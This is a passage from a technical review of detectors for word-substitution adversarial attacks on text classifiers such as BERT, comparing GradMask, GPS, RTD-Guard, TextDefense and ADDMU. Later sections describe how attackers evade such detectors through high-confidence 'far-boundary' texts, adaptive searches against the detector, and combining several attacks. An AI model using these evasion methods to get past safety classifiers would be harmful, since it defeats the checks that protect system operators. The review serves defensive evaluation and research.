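The last two columns use thresholds that catch 95% of adversarial texts. At those thresholds GradMask raises far fewer false alarms, so masking provides information that confidence alone doesn't. The advantage is less clear on SST-2's short texts, where GradMask has the lower AUC. The number of masked tokens also varies between settings, and if the researchers chose it using test results, GradMask's scores are somewhat too high.

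Moon and colleagues replaced the gradient with a brute-force search, masking every token in turn and keeping the largest change in confidence. AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 on IMDb and from 0.94 to 0.74 on AG News, which is surprising because the search finds the most influential token directly.

The search failed because it also found influential tokens in clean texts. On AG News, the average squared change for clean texts was 0.41 with the search and about 0.03 with the gradient. GradMask may therefore work partly because the gradient often misses the most influential word in a clean text.

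This result is hard to reconcile with other findings, though. A squared change of 0.41 corresponds to confidence falling from, say, 0.97 to 0.33. Clean news stories should rarely show drops that large if WDR detects attacks on them so well. In the TextDefense tests, the range of the deletion scores, which also depends on the most extreme words, had an average AUC of 0.915. The brute-force test used only 100 pairs of texts, so it needs repeating.

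GradMask's performance also depends on the type of classifier. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on AG News, its F1 was 0.90 to 0.97 with BERT but only 0.76 to 0.84 with a convolutional network, an older design that reads a few neighbouring words at a time. WDR still reached 0.91 to 0.94 with the convolutional network. Zhang and colleagues attribute GradMask's drop to the convolutional network's more moderate confidence, which leaves less room for confidence to change after masking.

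The GradMLMD detector uses gradients to decide which words to skip. It masks the 30% of words with the largest gradients, one at a time, and has a language model fill each gap in three ways. The score is based on how often the classifier's label changes. Skipping the other 70% of words lowered F1 by at most 0.005 in most settings.

Zhang and colleagues report that a perfect selection could also have skipped 86% of the words skipped using gradients, which they offer as evidence that gradients identify the right words to skip. But at least 70% of all words met that condition, so a random selection would have scored 70% or more. Gradients therefore improved on random selection by at most 16 percentage points.

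### Why gradients seemed to fail in TextDefense

Shen and colleagues also tried gradients in TextDefense, replacing each word's deletion score with the sum of the absolute gradients for that word before computing the entropy. The AUC was only 0.12 to 0.18 on Amazon and 0.22 to 0.26 on Yelp. They concluded that gradients can't capture a word's real importance. GPS, however, worked best when it used gradients to choose which words to mask.

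AUCs this low mean that adversarial texts usually scored *lower* than clean ones, as with the first quartile of the deletion scores. Flagging low values instead would give AUCs of 0.74 to 0.88. These are worse than deletion's 0.95 to 0.98, but they show that gradients contain a good deal of information about whether a text is adversarial.

The entropy formula probably caused the reversal. Deletion scores never exceed 1 in absolute value, so −x log x is never negative. Gradients have no such limit, and scores above 1 are plausible because BERT represents each token with 768 numbers and Shen and colleagues added up the slopes for all of them. A gradient score of 0.1 contributes 0.23 to the entropy score, but a score of 5 contributes −8.05. If adversarial texts have larger gradients, as the factor 1 − p suggests they should, their entropy scores could fall far below zero.

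They don't report the gradient values, so this explanation is untested. One explanation they suggest is that adversarial texts have small gradients because the texts lie near an extreme point of the loss. That would also reverse the AUC, but it fits poorly with their view that these texts lie near the decision boundary, where the loss is usually steep. Averaging the gradients without the entropy formula would show which explanation is right.

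The two results are compatible because GPS avoids the problem. It uses gradients mainly to rank words, and the ranking doesn't depend on whether the values are above or below 1. It also passes the values to a trained network, which can learn whether high or low values indicate an attack.

### How far the text's representation moves

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, which appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, measures a change inside the classifier instead of a change in its confidence:

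1. It ranks the words by gradient importance. If the classifier splits a word into several tokens, GPS adds up their scores.
2. It masks the 20 highest-ranked words one at a time.
3. For each masked version, it averages the vectors that the classifier's last layer produces for the tokens. This average is the text's embedding. GPS then measures how far the embedding has moved from that of the unmasked text.
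4. It arranges the distances and importance scores in the order of the text, with zeros for all other words, and passes them to a small recurrent network that labels the text clean or adversarial.

The distance between embeddings a and b is the cosine distance, 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

The average distance was about 0.014 for clean texts and 0.028 for adversarial ones. Across four ways of choosing words, adversarial texts were 1.89 times as sensitive as clean texts on average. The ratio was 1.93 with words chosen by gradient and 1.88 with words GPS chose at random.

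The result for random masking matters because the paper's abstract attributes the high sensitivity to the words the attacker altered. In a long review, most of 20 randomly chosen words would be unaltered, yet masking them had nearly the same relative effect. The whole text seems to become more sensitive, which agrees with the TextDefense finding that many unaltered words have high deletion scores. Cosine distance doesn't involve softmax, so softmax can't be the only reason adversarial texts are more sensitive.

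The network's accuracy did depend on how GPS chose the words. This table gives the averages over three datasets and two classifiers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa:

| Attack | GPS, random words | GPS, gradients | TextShield | Sharpness detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| TextFooler | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

(The sharpness detector measures how steeply the loss can rise around a text. The TextShield results come from a reimplementation, because no official code was available.)

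GPS averages over 85% accuracy, as the paper claims, but against BERT-Attack it exceeded 85% in only one of six settings. Its lowest accuracy against that attack was 75.5%, on IMDb with DeBERTa.

Choosing words by gradient instead of at random improved accuracy by about 0.10 to 0.12, but this doesn't prove that the gradient-chosen words are better ones to mask. The network receives the importance scores in the gradient version, while every chosen word gets a score of 1 in the random version. Since gradient importance contains the factor 1 − p, these scores could reveal the classifier's confidence to the network. A fairer test would mask the same words but hide their importance scores from the network.

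*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* also examines whether detection is better when the altered words rank near the top. The rank correlation was 0.90 on AG News and 0.72 on Yelp, but there was no clear relationship on IMDb. By attack, the correlation was 0.66 for BERT-Attack, 0.52 for TextFooler and about zero for DeepWordBug. On IMDb reviews that DeepWordBug had misspelled, even randomly chosen words gave an accuracy of about 0.93, so a detector can evidently recognise some adversarial texts without finding the altered words.

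GPS usually transferred well to other attacks. After training on TextFooler, it had an F1 of 0.92 on DeepWordBug and 0.84 on BERT-Attack. But after training on DeepWordBug, its F1 on BERT-Attack was 0.649, lower than the 0.667 that flagging every text in a balanced sample would give.

The paper's explanation for this drop is that DeepWordBug is the weaker attack and detectors transfer poorly from weak attacks to strong ones. Tokenisation may also contribute. A misspelled word often splits into several tokens, and GPS adds up their gradients, so the network may learn to rely on unusually high importance scores. BERT-Attack inserts ordinary words, many of which would not split. If so, training on both types of attack should help.

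### Masking words that look replaced

RTD-Guard relies on ELECTRA, a language model trained to recognise replaced words. During training, a second model, the generator, replaced about 15% of the tokens in each text with plausible alternatives, and ELECTRA classified each token as original or replaced. This task is close to detecting word-level attacks, which also replace words with plausible alternatives.

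Zhu and colleagues use ELECTRA without further training:

1. ELECTRA gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities, all at once.
3. It queries the classifier with the intact text and the masked text.
4. It squares the change in confidence in the original label and flags the text if the result exceeds 0.09, equivalent to a change of 0.3.

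The last two steps are practically the same as in GradMask. The main difference is how the detector chooses the words.

In one news story, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier's label changed from science and technology to world news, with a confidence of 0.54. ELECTRA marked all or part of each replacement, along with an unaltered "chief" elsewhere in the story. Masking these tokens restored the original label with a confidence of 0.96.

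RTD-Guard can restore the correct label without finding every altered word. In a story about an Olympic cyclist, the attack changed 11 words, and masking five of them was enough to restore the label "sports" with a confidence of 0.98. In a third story, RTD-Guard restored the correct label even though it wasted two of its five masks on stray symbols left over from web formatting.

Zhu and colleagues compared RTD-Guard with six detectors, using four attacks and three datasets: AG News, IMDb and Yelp. It had the highest AUC in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was TF-adj on IMDb, where RDE scored 0.980 and RTD-Guard 0.965. These are the averages over the three datasets for RTD-Guard and two detectors that also remove words:

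| Attack | AUC, RTD-Guard | AUC, WDR | AUC, GradMask | True positives, RTD-Guard | True positives, WDR | True positives, GradMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.984 | 0.969 | 0.968 | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| PWWS | 0.983 | 0.963 | 0.962 | 98% | 94% | 92% |
| BAE | 0.981 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 98% | 95% | 93% |
| TF-adj | 0.976 | 0.966 | 0.959 | 99% | 97% | 98% |

The true positive rates are measured at a false positive rate of 10%. RTD-Guard's lead over WDR is fairly consistent but small, averaging 0.016 in AUC. WDR scored between 0.953 and 0.975 in every setting. With the smallest version of ELECTRA, which has 14 million parameters instead of 335 million, RTD-Guard's average AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.970, close to WDR's 0.965.

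RTD-Guard's results depended little on how it removed the suspicious tokens. On AG News, deleting them, replacing them with unknown-word tokens or having a language model fill the gaps gave AUCs within about 0.015 of those from masking. The choice between deletion and masking matters less for this detector than for explanations that remove large parts of a text.

Looking for odd language without using the classifier works much less well. One of the six other detectors uses only perplexity, a measure of how poorly the language model GPT-2 predicts a text. Its AUC was 0.63 to 0.89 overall and no higher than 0.67 against BAE, whose replacements come from BERT and tend to fit their context. RTD-Guard scored at least 0.978 against BAE. It probably helps that ELECTRA was trained to detect replacements generated by another language model. But RTD-Guard also checks whether the suspicious words affect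 the classifier's label, which perplexity doesn't measure.

### Important words or out-of-place words

Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for preferring out-of-place words to important ones. The first is that label shift "severely degrades" detection based on word importance, since the detector has only the wrong label. The second is that important words are the wrong ones to mask in a clean text, because they often carry its meaning.

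WDR's results don't support the claim that label shift is a severe problem. WDR measures every word's effect using the wrong label, so if the problem were severe, its AUC should be substantially lower. But on average, its AUC is within 0.016 of RTD-Guard's. WDR has the advantage of training on adversarial examples, but training couldn't recover information that label shift had removed from the scores.

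The argument conflates finding the altered words with detecting an altered text. A detector only needs to find the words that the wrong label depends on, whether or not the attacker inserted them. Measuring each word's effect on that label is a sensible way to find them.

With two labels, using the wrong label can't change a gradient ranking of the words in the same text. Switching labels replaces the factor 1 − p with p for every word, so their order stays the same. Only the attacker's changes to the text can alter the ranking, so the change in label doesn't affect which words GradMask chooses on IMDb and Yelp.

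AG News has four labels, so label shift could hurt detection more there. RTD-Guard's average AUC lead over GradMask was largest on AG News, at 0.030, compared with 0.021 on IMDb and 0.009 on Yelp. But its lead over WDR was slightly smaller on AG News than on the other two datasets. Label shift may therefore hurt GradMask somewhat when there are several labels, but there is no sign that it hurts importance-based detection in general.

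Importance rankings also find many of the altered words despite the wrong label, though they are far from perfect. With RoBERTa, GradMask's top five tokens included 72% of the altered ones on IMDb and 49% on AG News. With DistilBERT, the shares were only 48% and 32%. In the GPS tests on Yelp, the 20 words with the largest gradients included over 80% of the altered words when the attack had changed six words or fewer.

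The argument about clean texts is more convincing. Masking "gripping", the only word of praise in the short review invented earlier, could change the label even though the text is unaltered. ELECTRA is unlikely to mark "gripping" as a replacement. Zhu and colleagues say that in clean texts ELECTRA tends to pick names, rare terms and connecting words, which usually matter less for the label.

They tested this by masking more tokens. As the number increased, GradMask's F1 fell, mainly because it flagged more clean texts, while RTD-Guard's stayed stable or improved. Moon and colleagues' brute-force search failed for a similar reason. However, their results show no harm from masking up to three tokens on IMDb. Masking three tokens instead of one raised the average squared change from 0.32 to 0.60 for adversarial texts, but only from 0.03 to 0.04 for clean ones. The problem probably becomes serious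 only when a detector masks many important words at once or uses only the single most influential one.

WDR and TextDefense are less exposed to it because they mask or delete one word at a time and use the scores of many words. This protection is weaker in short texts, as WDR's false alarms on Rotten Tomatoes reviews showed.

RTD-Guard's approach should also help most on short texts, but the benchmark has no dataset of single-sentence reviews. Its shortest texts are AG News stories, with a median length of 44 words. Masking five tokens in a 20-word review would remove about a quarter of the text, which could easily include some of the words that determine the label.

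## Adversarial texts that the classifier misreads with high confidence

Nearly all the results so far come from attacks that stop as soon as the label changes. An attacker can instead keep changing words until the classifier assigns the wrong label with high confidence. The attacker does not need to query the detector or even know that it exists.

### TextDefense under stricter targets

Shen and colleagues ran this test on TextDefense. TextBugger, TextFooler and PWWS had to push the classifier's confidence in the true label below 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 or 0.02, instead of just below 0.5. In the last three columns, the first figure is the attack success rate before any detection, and the second is the share of words changed:

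| Target | Average AUC | TextBugger | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.908 | 67%, 35% | 93%, 13% | 87%, 11% |
| 0.10 | 0.833 | 57%, 38% | 91%, 16% | 81%, 13% |
| 0.05 | 0.748 | 46%, 40% | 87%, 19% | 72%, 14% |
| 0.02 | 0.645 | 30%, 41% | 76%, 23% | 57%, 16% |

At the strictest target, the AUC was between 0.60 and 0.67 for all three attacks, which Shen and colleagues call "almost unusable". TextBugger usually failed to reach this target, and when it succeeded, it changed 41% of the words. The other two attacks still succeeded on most texts.

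The altered texts also became less natural. Shen and colleagues measured this with a classifier trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. It accepted about 42% of TextFooler's texts at the first and mildest target, and 22% at the last. For PWWS, the share fell from 44% to 33%. But the classifier already rejected most of the texts at the mildest target, where TextDefense still detected them well.

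This fall in AUC is expected, given the link between confidence and deletion scores. If deleting any one word of a text lowered the margin by 0.5, the average entropy score would be 0.22 when the classifier's confidence in the wrong label was 0.80, but only 0.055 when it was 0.98. Shen and colleagues recommend thresholds of 0.04 to 0.07, so the first score is far above that range and the second is in the middle of it.

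Redundancy probably adds to the problem. To reach the strictest target, TextFooler changed 23% of the words instead of 13%, so more words may support the wrong label, and deleting any one of them may have less effect while the others remain.

The steep fall in AUC also suggests that adversarial texts have so many high word scores mainly because they lie close to the decision boundary. Shen and colleagues instead attribute the high scores to the extra influence of irrelevant words.

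Even at the strictest target, TextDefense did somewhat better than guessing, so irrelevant words may still have some influence. But the classifier's confidence on many clean texts is well above 0.98, and this difference in confidence alone could produce an AUC above 0.5. Shen and colleagues don't report how confident the classifier was about the clean texts.

### Other detectors on far-boundary texts

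RDE, the detector based on unusual internal features, shares TextDefense's weakness. In the tests for *ADDMU*, the classifier's two highest probabilities were far apart for the adversarial texts that RDE missed and closer together for those it detected, so RDE was largely detecting closeness to the decision boundary.

The researchers then created "far-boundary" texts by modifying existing attacks to require a confidence of at least 0.9 in the wrong label (0.7 on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with three labels). They chose these thresholds so that average confidence would be about the same for adversarial and clean texts.

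The extra condition lowered TextFooler's success rate only slightly, from 95.1% to 94.8% on SST-2, from 93.8% to 93.7% on Yelp and from 81.4% to 77.4% on AG News. The attack needed only 4% to 14% more queries.

This table gives the share of TextFooler's texts that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 10%, first for ordinary texts and then for far-boundary ones:

| Detector | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp |
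|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 64% → 31% | 95% → 82% | 74% → 66% |
| RDE | 63% → 32% | 96% → 72% | 72% → 32% |
| FGWS | 63% → 62% | 83% → 85% | 67% → 72% |
| Perplexity | 31% → 42% | 76% → 83% | 46% → 50% |
| ADDMU | 67% → 62% | 99% → 98% | 79% → 73% |

Detection performance fell most for confidence and RDE. It fell little for FGWS, which replaces rare words with common synonyms, and improved for perplexity, presumably because the attack had to insert more odd words. Neither FGWS nor perplexity depends much on how close a text is to the decision boundary.

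*ADDMU* mistakenly describes the results of RDE and a similar detector as worse than random guessing because their F1 scores fell below 0.5. A detector that flagged a random 10% of a balanced sample would have an F1 of only 0.17. RDE had an F1 of 0.45 and an AUC of 0.815 on SST-2, so it was much weaker than before but still far better than chance.

Confidence alone also kept an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on these three datasets, even though average confidence was about the same for adversarial and clean texts, probably because the scores are distributed differently. An attack that stops at 0.9 produces many texts just above 0.9, while most clean texts are close to 1 and a few are much lower. An attacker who aimed for higher confidence could remove more of the difference.

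The ADDMU detector combines two measures of uncertainty. One is the classifier's average uncertainty under random masking, described earlier. The other leaves the text intact but runs the classifier ten times with a random 20% of its internal units switched off. It then computes how much each label's probability varies between runs and averages this over the labels:

model uncertainty = (1/K) Σ_i (1/N) Σ_j (p_ij − p̄_i)²,

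where K is the number of labels, N is the number of runs, p_ij is the probability of label i in run j, and p̄_i is the average of that probability over all runs. The detector converts each measure into the share of clean texts that are at least as uncertain, and flags the text if the product of the two shares is small. If 4% of clean texts match its model uncertainty and 5% match its uncertainty under masking, the product is 0.002.

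Random masking also removes words, and its results show that doing so can reveal something that the classifier's confidence doesn't. On ordinary SST-2 texts from TextFooler, masking alone caught 61%, slightly fewer than confidence alone. On far-boundary SST-2 texts, masking caught 55% and confidence only 31%. On far-boundary AG News texts, masking caught 97% and confidence 82%.

TextDefense may miss this information because it removes only one word at a time. Masking up to 40% of the words can remove several supporting words at once and bring the text back to the steep part of the curve. *ADDMU* doesn't include TextDefense or WDR in its comparison, so this is a conjecture.

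On far-boundary texts, the ADDMU detector's true positive rate fell from 73% to 51% for TextBugger on SST-2 and from 69% to 54% for TextFooler on SNLI. The paper's claim that ADDMU keeps more than 90% of its performance on these texts therefore doesn't hold in every case.

Later researchers have not always used this harder test. *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that adds one fixed vector to the numbers representing a text and flags the text if its label changes. Gao and colleagues expect adversarial texts to change label more easily because these texts lie closer to the decision boundary, an assumption that far-boundary texts would undermine. On AG News, the detector was right for 94% to 96% of texts, but the attacks were the standard versions of TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack.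 The results given earlier for GPS and RTD-Guard also come from standard attacks, so none of these results show how well the detectors catch far-boundary texts.

### Do the missed texts still mean the same?

Shen and colleagues accept that the TextFooler and PWWS attacks may get past TextDefense when set to produce high-confidence errors. But they argue that most of the resulting texts no longer mean the same as the originals and therefore aren't adversarial. In one review, a "great" book that was "very beneficial" to literature classes became a "whopping" one that was "terribly preferable". In another, "stylish" salt and pepper grinders became "overdressed". They conclude that TextDefense still works against "real" adversarial texts.

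The examples are fair but inconclusive. Shen and colleagues don't count how many texts changed meaning. In the four reviews they print, the classifier ended up 81% to 87% confident in the wrong label, which corresponds to the mildest target, where the average AUC was still 0.91. One example is also debatable, because PWWS changed a "great" product to a "bully" one and called the grinders "capital", and both words are old-fashioned praise.

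More importantly, the objection also applies to the texts that TextDefense detected, because the same attacks produced them using the same sources of synonyms. Anyone who excludes texts with a changed meaning from the misses would also have to exclude them from the detections.

The reply is more convincing for toxic comments. PWWS replaced "stupid" with "stunned" and "suck" with "draw", which removed the abuse. It also replaced harmless words such as "made" and "know" with swear words, which made a polite comment abusive. The classifier's new label was correct for these texts, so a detector was right to let them pass, although the test counted this as a mistake. On Twitter, TextDefense caught only 68% of PWWS's texts at the recommended threshold, compared with 91% of TextFooler's and 86% of TextBugger's.

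The loss of abusive meaning can't be the whole explanation, though. TextBugger often disguises an abusive word with a misspelling or a look-alike letter that people can still read, while TextFooler replaced "stupid" with "farcical" in one comment. If lost meaning were the main problem, detection should work better on TextBugger, but the AUC on Twitter was 0.88 for TextBugger and 0.93 for TextFooler.

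High confidence may be part of the reason. Shen and colleagues print four altered comments that the classifier labeled harmless with 97% or 98% confidence. When a single word makes a comment toxic, disguising that word may leave nothing in the text to lower the classifier's confidence. An ordinary attack could then produce a high-confidence error even if it wasn't designed to.

### The case of BERT-Attack

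Shen and colleagues also tested TextDefense on five other attacks, and those results seem to contradict their reply. Their rule is that a text's meaning has barely changed if its similarity to the original is above 0.9, as measured by a model that compares sentences. The first three columns of numbers below come from their tests. The last comes from Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, who asked 378 people to judge reviews of up to 50 words, and gives the share of altered reviews that readers labelled correctly:

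| Attack | AUC of TextDefense | Acceptable English | Similarity | Labelled correctly by readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 0.85 | 82% | 0.96 | 71% |
| BAE | 0.93 | 70% | 0.97 | 55% |
| DeepWordBug | 0.96 | 30% | 0.85 | not tested |
| IGA | 0.97 | 37% | 0.88 | 88% |
| Kuleshov and colleagues | 0.99 | 59% | 0.92 | 87% |

TextDefense has its lowest AUC on BERT-Attack. By Shen and colleagues' own measures, BERT-Attack's texts are the most acceptable in the table and the second most similar to the originals. BERT-Attack also fooled the classifier on 98% of texts, more often than any other attack in the table.

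This counterexample is weakened by the fact that the readers labelled only 71% of BERT-Attack's reviews correctly, compared with 89% of unaltered reviews and 86% of TextFooler's. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) found a similar order when people judged individual replacements in context. On a scale from 1 to 7 for preserved meaning, TextFooler averaged 3.47, PWWS 2.70, BERT-Attack 2.55 and BAE 1.85. Hauser, Meng and colleagues point out that a word can fit its context without preserving the meaning, so a bad replacement can score highly on automatic measures.

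Changed labels could explain TextDefense's low AUC on BERT-Attack. If TextDefense had an AUC of 0.97 on texts that kept their label, and 0.5 on the others because they looked exactly like clean texts, its overall AUC would be 0.85 if about 26% of the texts had changed their label. Readers gave 29% of BERT-Attack's reviews the wrong label, but some of this was ordinary disagreement, since they also mislabelled 11% of the originals.

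The same calculation gives too low an AUC for BAE. Readers mislabelled 45% of BAE's reviews, which would imply an AUC of about 0.76, but TextDefense reached 0.93. Either TextDefense flags many texts whose label really changed, or BAE's texts in the two studies were too different to compare. The BERT-Attack result therefore doesn't settle whether the reply is right.

### How strictly to judge meaning

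Whether a text counts as adversarial also depends on how strictly it must preserve the original's meaning and label. Jin and colleagues described TextFooler's texts as preserving meaning, grammar and the label that people would give. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), however, reports that most attacks fooled their classifiers, but often with unnatural texts that didn't properly keep their original label. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning. The average answer was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, closer to "not sure" than to "agree".

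Part of the problem is that the sources of replacement words often supply words with the wrong meaning. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news stories. Only 20% of the replacements were synonyms for the original word as it was used, and 75% were synonyms for another of its senses. For example, "urge" can replace "recommend" in advice about travel, but not in "I highly recommend it". When BERT proposed 30 candidates for a hidden word, the list contained an average of only 0.08 synonyms with the right sense.

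Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve the text's meaning. Their standard is very strict, because a text passes only if every replacement in it is acceptable. People accepted 24% of TextFooler's replacements. If the judgements are independent, a text with two replacements has a 6% chance of passing and a text with three has a 1.4% chance.

This standard would rule out almost every text in the TextDefense tests, including the ones TextDefense detected. The tests would then contain hardly any "real" adversarial texts, so they could not support the claim that TextDefense works against them.

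A milder standard requires only that readers would still give the text its original label, which is what matters to a company that sorts reviews. The two standards can give very different results. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers labelled 86% of TextFooler's reviews correctly but rated them only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving the meaning. They noticed that the wording had changed but could still tell whether the reviewer was pleased.

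The best evidence for the reply under this milder standard comes from *ADDMU*. The researchers had people relabel texts that their detector had caught or missed, using ordinary attacks that stop early. The last column is a calculation from their figures and covers only texts whose sentiment had not changed:

| Dataset and attack | Sentiment changed, caught texts | Sentiment changed, missed texts | True positive rate, all texts | True positive rate, unchanged sentiment |
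|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 13% | 36% | 67% | 74% |
| SST-2, BAE | 14% | 60% | 46% | 65% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 21% | 41% | 79% | 83% |
| Yelp, BAE | 23% | 43% | 73% | 78% |

The adversarial texts that the detector missed were much more likely to have changed in sentiment. In one, a "bright sheen" had become a "bad sheen". Removing such texts improves the detector's measured performance, especially against BAE on SST-2. But 40% to 64% of the missed texts had kept their sentiment, so many of the misses were real detection errors.

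For high-confidence texts, the reply also requires the meaning to change much more often as the attacker aims for higher confidence in the wrong label. In the *ADDMU* study, people rated from 1 to 5 how well the meaning was preserved in ordinary adversarial texts and in far-boundary ones, where the wrong label had to reach 0.9. The average fell only from 3.96 for ordinary texts to 3.90 for far-boundary texts on SST-2, and from 4.11 to 4.08 on Yelp. TextDefense's average AUC, however, had already dropped to 0.83 at the equivalent target.

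Some far-boundary texts in *ADDMU* also differ very little from the originals. Replacing "Game" with "play" in "Video Game Awards" alone made the classifier 90% confident in the wrong topic. In a story about Cisco's new research centre, "announced" became "mentioned", "years" became "decades" and "center" became "centre". The classifier then chose the wrong topic with 95% confidence. The change to "decades" alters a fact, but no reader would assign the story to a different topic because of it.

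The reply could still hold at the strictest target, which raises the wrong label's confidence to 0.98. Under the same assumptions as for BERT-Attack, about 69% of the texts would need to have changed their label to bring the AUC down to 0.645, which seems high. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between the share of words changed (up to 40%) and how often readers gave the right label. But readers found heavily altered texts less clear, and none of these studies asked people about texts made to reach 0.98 confidence.

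Morris and colleagues built a stricter version of TextFooler, and its outputs are the closest approximation to a set of "real" adversarial texts. It accepts a replacement only if the new word and sentence are very similar to the originals and the change adds no grammatical errors. People rated its texts at about 4 out of 5 for preserved meaning, but its success rate on three review datasets was only 5% to 14%, compared with 85% to 93% for the original attack.

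This is the TF-adj attack from the RTD-Guard tests. WDR's average AUC against it was 0.966, about the same as against ordinary TextFooler, so detectors can catch adversarial texts that preserve the original meaning well, at least when the attack stops early. If TF-adj also had to make the classifier confident in its wrong label, it would probably succeed even less often, which would support Shen and colleagues' view that such texts are rare. Testing TextDefense on the few that succeed would show whether it can detect them.

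## Attackers who search against the detector itself

An attacker who aims for high confidence can get past TextDefense without knowing that it exists. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and searches for a text that both fools the classifier and passes the detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on defences for image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker builds after the defence is complete, using what they know about it. The only restriction is the threat model, which is the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and may change.

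### Why a fixed set of texts is not enough

A detector's score on a fixed set of adversarial texts measures only how well it catches the versions the attack stopped at. Most original texts have many other versions that the classifier would mislabel, and an adaptive attacker needs only one that the detector doesn't flag.

Suppose a detector flags 95% of adversarial texts, and an attacker can produce 20 adversarial versions of one review. If the detector's decisions were independent, the chance that at least one version passes would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. In practice the versions share most of their words, so the detector will tend to flag all of them or none, which lowers the chance. But the attacker can choose which versions to try, which raises it. An adaptive attacker can therefore succeed more than 5% of the time, even if the detector has a true positive rate of 95% on a fixed set.

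Designers of defences often underestimate this problem even when they test for it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, mostly for image classifiers. The designers of nearly all thirteen had run their own adaptive attacks. Tramèr's team still broke every defence with consistently simpler attacks, and found that most of the defences added no robustness.

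One of the thirteen, *The Odds are Odd*, is closely related to the detectors discussed here. It adds random noise to an image and checks whether the logits change in an unusual way. Mosca and colleagues list it among the logit-based image detectors whose approach they adapted for WDR. Its failure shows that an attacker can search for inputs that lack this kind of instability, though it doesn't prove that WDR would fail too.

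Tramèr and colleagues describe a sound test as an investigation in which the tester studies the defence and its code, forms a hypothesis about why it might fail, builds an attack based on that hypothesis, and learns from each failed attempt. The attack should target the whole defence, or the one component it depends on. A better value of the quantity the search optimises should bring the attacker closer to success. Rerunning an attack that broke an earlier defence isn't enough, because no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and they conclude that adaptive testing can't be automated.

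This standard is harder to meet for text. Pixel values are continuous, so an attacker with access to an image classifier's internals can follow gradients towards a better input. A text attacker must choose among separate words, usually one at a time and without revisiting earlier choices. When such a search fails, either no suitable text exists or the search was too weak to find it, and an evaluator can't tell which from the success rate alone.

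### Nine attacks on TextDefense

Shen and colleagues tested TextDefense against attackers who knew about it. The attackers could change at most 20% of a text's words, to keep it readable and grammatical. The researchers derived thresholds between 0.04 and 0.07 from 1,000 adversarial texts they had generated with TextBugger and TextFooler.

They then ran nine attacks, three of which are new here. One, by Pruthi and colleagues, misspells words. CheckList makes simple edits such as changing names, and A2T is a fast word-substitution attack designed to produce training examples. These are the success rates, with only unflagged texts counted when the detector is in place:

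| Attack | No detector | Threshold 0.07 | Threshold 0.06 | Threshold 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82.9% | 36.7% | 30.8% | 11.0% |
| PWWS | 81.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% | 7.9% |
| TextBugger | 69.4% | 34.2% | 26.3% | 7.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 62.3% | 15.0% | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 61.3% | 24.0% | 20.0% | 8.3% |
| BAE | 37.3% | 13.1% | 10.2% | 3.1% |
| A2T | 29.8% | 9.0% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
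| Pruthi and colleagues | 9.0% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| CheckList | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| *Texts that resisted all nine* | 8.2% | 45.0% | 53.4% | 75.0% |

The last row is the most informative. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running many attacks and scoring each input by whichever attack does best on it. If one attack succeeds on three texts out of ten and another succeeds on three different ones, each has a success rate of only 30%, but together they succeed on 60%. At the threshold of 0.04, no single attack succeeded on more than 11% of the texts, but at least one of the nine succeeded on 25%.

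The attacks also overlapped less. Without a detector, texts that fell to at least one of the nine attacks fell to 4.7 of them on average (the sum of the nine success rates divided by the share of texts that fell). At 0.04, the average was only 1.7. The attacks that still worked succeeded on largely different texts, so a tenth attack would probably have succeeded on texts that the nine missed. Shen's team claim 75% robustness only "under the current attacks".

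Some of that 75% may also be texts that TextDefense would have flagged even without alteration, since it flagged 17% of clean texts at this threshold.

### How adaptive were the nine attacks?

The preprint doesn't explain how the attacks took the detector into account, but the results show that they didn't stop at the first change of label. At the threshold of 0.07, TextDefense flagged 95% of the ordinary adversarial texts from TextBugger and TextFooler. If TextFooler had stopped as usual, about 5% of its successes would have evaded detection, for a success rate of about 4%, but its actual rate was 36.7%. At 0.04, the detector flagged 100% of the ordinary adversarial texts, to the nearest percentage point, and TextFooler still had a success rate of 11.0%.

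The attacks must therefore have kept changing words until the text was both mislabelled and unflagged. The experiment shows why fixed sets mislead. With the same detector and the same sources of replacement words, TextFooler was about nine times as successful as the fixed set would suggest, because it continued past the first change of label.

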